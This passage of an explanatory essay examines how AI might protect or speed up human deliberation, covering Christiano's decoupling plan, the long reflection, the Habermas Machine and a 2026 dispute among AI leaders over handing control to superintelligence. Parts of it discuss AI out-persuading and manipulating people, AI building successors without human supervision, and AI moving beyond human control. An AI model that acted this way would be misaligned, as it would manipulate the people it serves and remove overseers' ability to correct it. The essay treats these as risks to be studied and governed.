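Christiano himself raised several difficulties with the plan, and persuasion worried him most. Alice and Bob can't deliberate well in isolation, because they learn from each other and need to reconcile what they want. But every conversation also lets each influence the other by filtering facts or playing on fears. That gives both a motive to become smarter quickly, which is the sort of race the plan was meant to prevent.

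Christiano suggested that two parties might think separately for a long time, or agree in advance not to manipulate each other. Separation would prevent them from learning from each other, and either might turn hostile while apart. An agreement would have to define manipulation, and philosophers still disagree about what it is. He expected the problem to be messy and doubted that anyone could fully separate deliberation from competition.

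Later persuasion experiments make this difficulty look worse. If AI can out-argue champion debaters, Alice probably needs her own AI to screen her messages. But that AI would also control which arguments she hears, so protecting herself from Bob would make her more dependent on its judgment of what counts as manipulation.

Slow talks also make political agreement harder. Before either knows who will become more powerful, Alice and Bob both have reason to promise each other fair treatment. If competition runs much faster than their talks, one of them may win before they are ready to agree, and the winner has less reason to promise anything. Christiano suggested, among other things, that they could quickly agree not to look at the result of the competition until they had negotiated a fuller agreement. He also suggested that the winner could simulate what the loser would have done in the winner's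 position. He called these ideas weird, and they would require a lot from whoever is ahead.

### Does competition keep people honest?

Some mistakes also put a group at a competitive disadvantage. Christiano gave the example of a community whose habits of thought lead it to repeated errors about the world. Ordinarily, groups with more accurate beliefs would outcompete it. If AI guaranteed the community its share of resources, the community could spend that share on projects nobody really likes, and nothing would force it to notice its errors.

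Wei Dai, a computer scientist, pressed this point in the discussion of Christiano's essay. He asked whether competition is the only reason people have deliberated as well as they have. He argued that our present standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered. Without that pressure, these standards might drift as clothing fashions do, because people choose beliefs partly to signal loyalty or intelligence. He added that new technology, such as cable news and social media, can disrupt good habits of thought without anyone intending it.

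Christiano replied that he saw little evidence for widespread, permanent backsliding. He thought many of the scenarios where societies went backwards depended on insecure property and threats of violence, both of which decoupling would remove. Dai answered that nobody can observe the far future, but he could already see severe backsliding. People close to him, including one he had trusted with much of his money, had become certain that the 2020 American election was stolen, and he could not talk them out of it.

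Dai and Christiano also roughly estimated how much of the future's potential value humanity would lose through failures of deliberation. Dai guessed well over half, and Christiano guessed about 20%. Christiano attributed half of his figure to errors that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and he thought competition might prevent perhaps half of those. He attributed the rest to harder problems, which he thought competition mostly wouldn't help with. Neither estimate rests on data. The estimates differ mainly because Christiano expects most people to abandon bad ideas eventually and Dai doesn't.

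Christiano has the stronger argument about competition as a remedy, because competition favors beliefs that help people win, and a false belief can do that. But his reply does not resolve Dai's fear. If a group can instruct its AI to preserve the group's current beliefs permanently, it may never get the chance to abandon them. Christiano agreed that this lock-in was one of his largest concerns after alignment, and he was inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible. Such a restriction would override people's present judgment for the sake of what they might later think, so even the plan that leaves deliberation to people needs some paternalism to protect it.

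Careful owners may also fall behind. An AI that keeps improving itself, or builds its own successors, has to make sure each new version still serves its owner. Owners who don't mind what their AI's successors value can skip those checks and expand faster. If the checks take a lot of time or resources, patient people will own a shrinking share of the world while they think.

### The long reflection

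Toby Ord and William MacAskill, philosophers associated with the effective altruism movement, have proposed something similar on a larger scale. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. Humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. It then enters a *long reflection*, during which it considers what kind of future would be best and avoids actions that can't be undone. Finally, it works to achieve that future. Ordinary life would go on during the reflection, and not everyone would have to take part.

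In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill thinks it would be worth spending centuries on reflection before settling other star systems or locking in humanity's values. If the future could last for millions of years, a few centuries' delay would do little harm compared with a permanent mistake. Christiano gave a similar reason for not rushing to settle space, estimating that each year of delay would lose around a billionth of its value. The trade-off is different for Ines because her buyer leaves at midnight.

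The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that the idea was unworkable without a very powerful world government. Irreversible change comes from dramatic events like nuclear war, but also from millions of small decisions about work, family and technology that add up over decades. Preventing it for centuries would require someone to supervise far more of life than stopping a few specific catastrophes would. The supervisors would hold enormous power, including the power to decide when, or whether, the reflection ended.

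MacAskill doubts that anything like a full long reflection will happen and treats it as an ideal to approximate. He also recognises the paradox that a society may have to lock in some rules, such as protection for free debate, to stop anyone from locking in everything else. This is a sensible reply to the charge that long reflection is impractical, but it concedes part of Hanson's point about power, because somebody has to write and enforce those rules. Decoupling needs less central control because each person's AI protects them, but it still needs a way to stop the strongest AI from taking what the others protect.

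### AI that writes a group's statement

An AI could try to make deliberation faster instead of protecting its slow pace. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that political decisions are legitimate when they could win agreement in a free exchange of reasons.

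Groups of about five people in Britain answered questions about public policy, including universal childcare. Each member privately wrote an opinion. A language model turned the opinions into several candidate statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose the statements that members saw. Members rated these statements and wrote criticisms of them. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements, and the members chose between the revisions.

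The experiments involved 5,734 people. In 56% of comparisons, group members preferred the system's statement to one by a human mediator who had read the same opinions. Outside judges also rated the system's statements higher for clarity and fairness. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, while groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge in this way. The researchers repeated the process in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people, and opinions again moved closer together.

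Participants only modestly preferred the system to human mediators, but it can serve hundreds of groups at once, while a traditional citizens' assembly usually takes several weekends. Its revised statements also gave noticeable weight to dissenters' criticisms rather than just restating the majority's view. This matters because, in an earlier experiment by Bakker and colleagues (2022), group members were more likely to reject the model's statement when the researchers had secretly left their opinions out of its input.

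But people can accept a statement without having deliberated. Members never questioned one another or had to defend their views to someone who disagreed. The system chose statements by predicted approval, which favors vague wording. Marco, Lena and Ines might all endorse "the family should treat the house with respect for our parents and for everyone's finances" and still disagree about whether to sell it. Melanie Garson, a specialist in conflict resolution at University College London, objected that the process gave people no chance to explain their feelings and so develop empathy for the other side. She also worried that some minorities would be too small to affect the statement but would suffer most from a decision based on it.

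The convergence is also hard to interpret. Members may have learned from a fair account of one another's views, or they may have been swayed by a fluent text presented as the group's view. The system did not check facts, so a group could also converge on a mistake.

*Generative Social Choice* (2023), by Fish, Gölz and colleagues, used a language model to produce five statements rather than one, chosen so that different sections of a population would each find their view in the set. Of 100 Americans asked about personalised chatbots, 93 felt that the set represented them mostly or perfectly. Such a set describes disagreement more accurately than a single statement, but the group still has to resolve it. For the three heirs, it would restate the table of their rankings in prose without settling their disagreement.

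In *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud accept using such tools to discover possible agreements, but warn against using them to make binding decisions or to justify outcomes after the fact. They add that a system that collects a group's opinions also helps to form them, much as Slovic argued about questions put to individuals.

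People may be reluctant to take part in deliberation run by AI. In an experiment published in 2025, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found that they were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be of lower quality. If mostly AI enthusiasts join, a faster process will produce a less representative answer.

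### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether humanity should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems once this is safe. According to Mills, supporters reason that if AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to driverless cars, arguing that people should drive much less once there is statistical evidence that the cars are safer.

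Others hold that people should keep the power to decide even if AI would decide better. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to "have the agency over the future." His colleague Dean Ball describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will take over running society. He told a Harvard audience that people share this view because they think the takeover is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

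Mills wrote that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, held views close to supporting a handover, citing his past remarks that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. He replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Amodei argued AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which more efficient decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

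Amodei opposed letting AI govern society but had mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as designing a cancer drug or driving a car. He thought some automation might need to slow down or stop, particularly if AI was building its successors without enough human supervision. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

His distinction shows why the comparison with driverless cars is weak. Nearly everyone agrees that a car should reach its destination without hitting anyone, so accident statistics can show whether AI drives better than people do. But people disagree about what would count as a better way to divide a country's wealth, so no similar statistic can show that AI is better at choosing one. The distinction is harder to draw when AI does many tasks. If AI systems run hospitals, write laws for ministers to sign and manage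 most investment, each may be completing a task, but together they may leave elected officials little to decide. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand the finance and politics that govern their lives.

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that the disavowal matched Amodei's earlier public statements, but he criticises the whole industry in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argues that companies reject a handover, but that the alternatives he has seen, apart from not building superintelligence at all, are either worse or too unstable to last. He quotes an OpenAI employee who observes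 that organisations, whatever their original goal, end up giving more of themselves over to AI because those that do so succeed. This is Christiano's worry about competition, which would apply even if nobody favoured a handover.

### Proposals to keep people in control

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safeguards improved and people's abilities grew. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's argument that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond our understanding.

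That is a serious objection to decoupling. Christiano's patient owners must eventually tell their AIs what to do with everything they have gathered. After decades in which the AIs did all the competing, the owners might know what they wanted but be unable to tell whether they were getting it. OpenAI's answer is to limit part of the competition, which is closer to the pause that Christiano considered hard to arrange. Any company that ignored the limits would gain an advantage over those that kept to them.

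The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on the same day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) states his core principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems." He wants elected governments to shape AI's future and warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four parts:

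- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first of these depends on whose wants count when people disagree, which the phrase "human control" does not specify. A single government or company could control an AI perfectly and use it against everyone else. Burnham's reference to elected governments narrows the possibilities, but elected governments also compete, and each may hesitate to slow its own companies while others carry on.

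Nobody knows how much time there is to negotiate. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces part of a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute that Burnham read to Parliament's Liaison Committee. In it, the institute reports evidence that AI is already speeding up the development of new models, and says it is "highly uncertain" how far this will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement.
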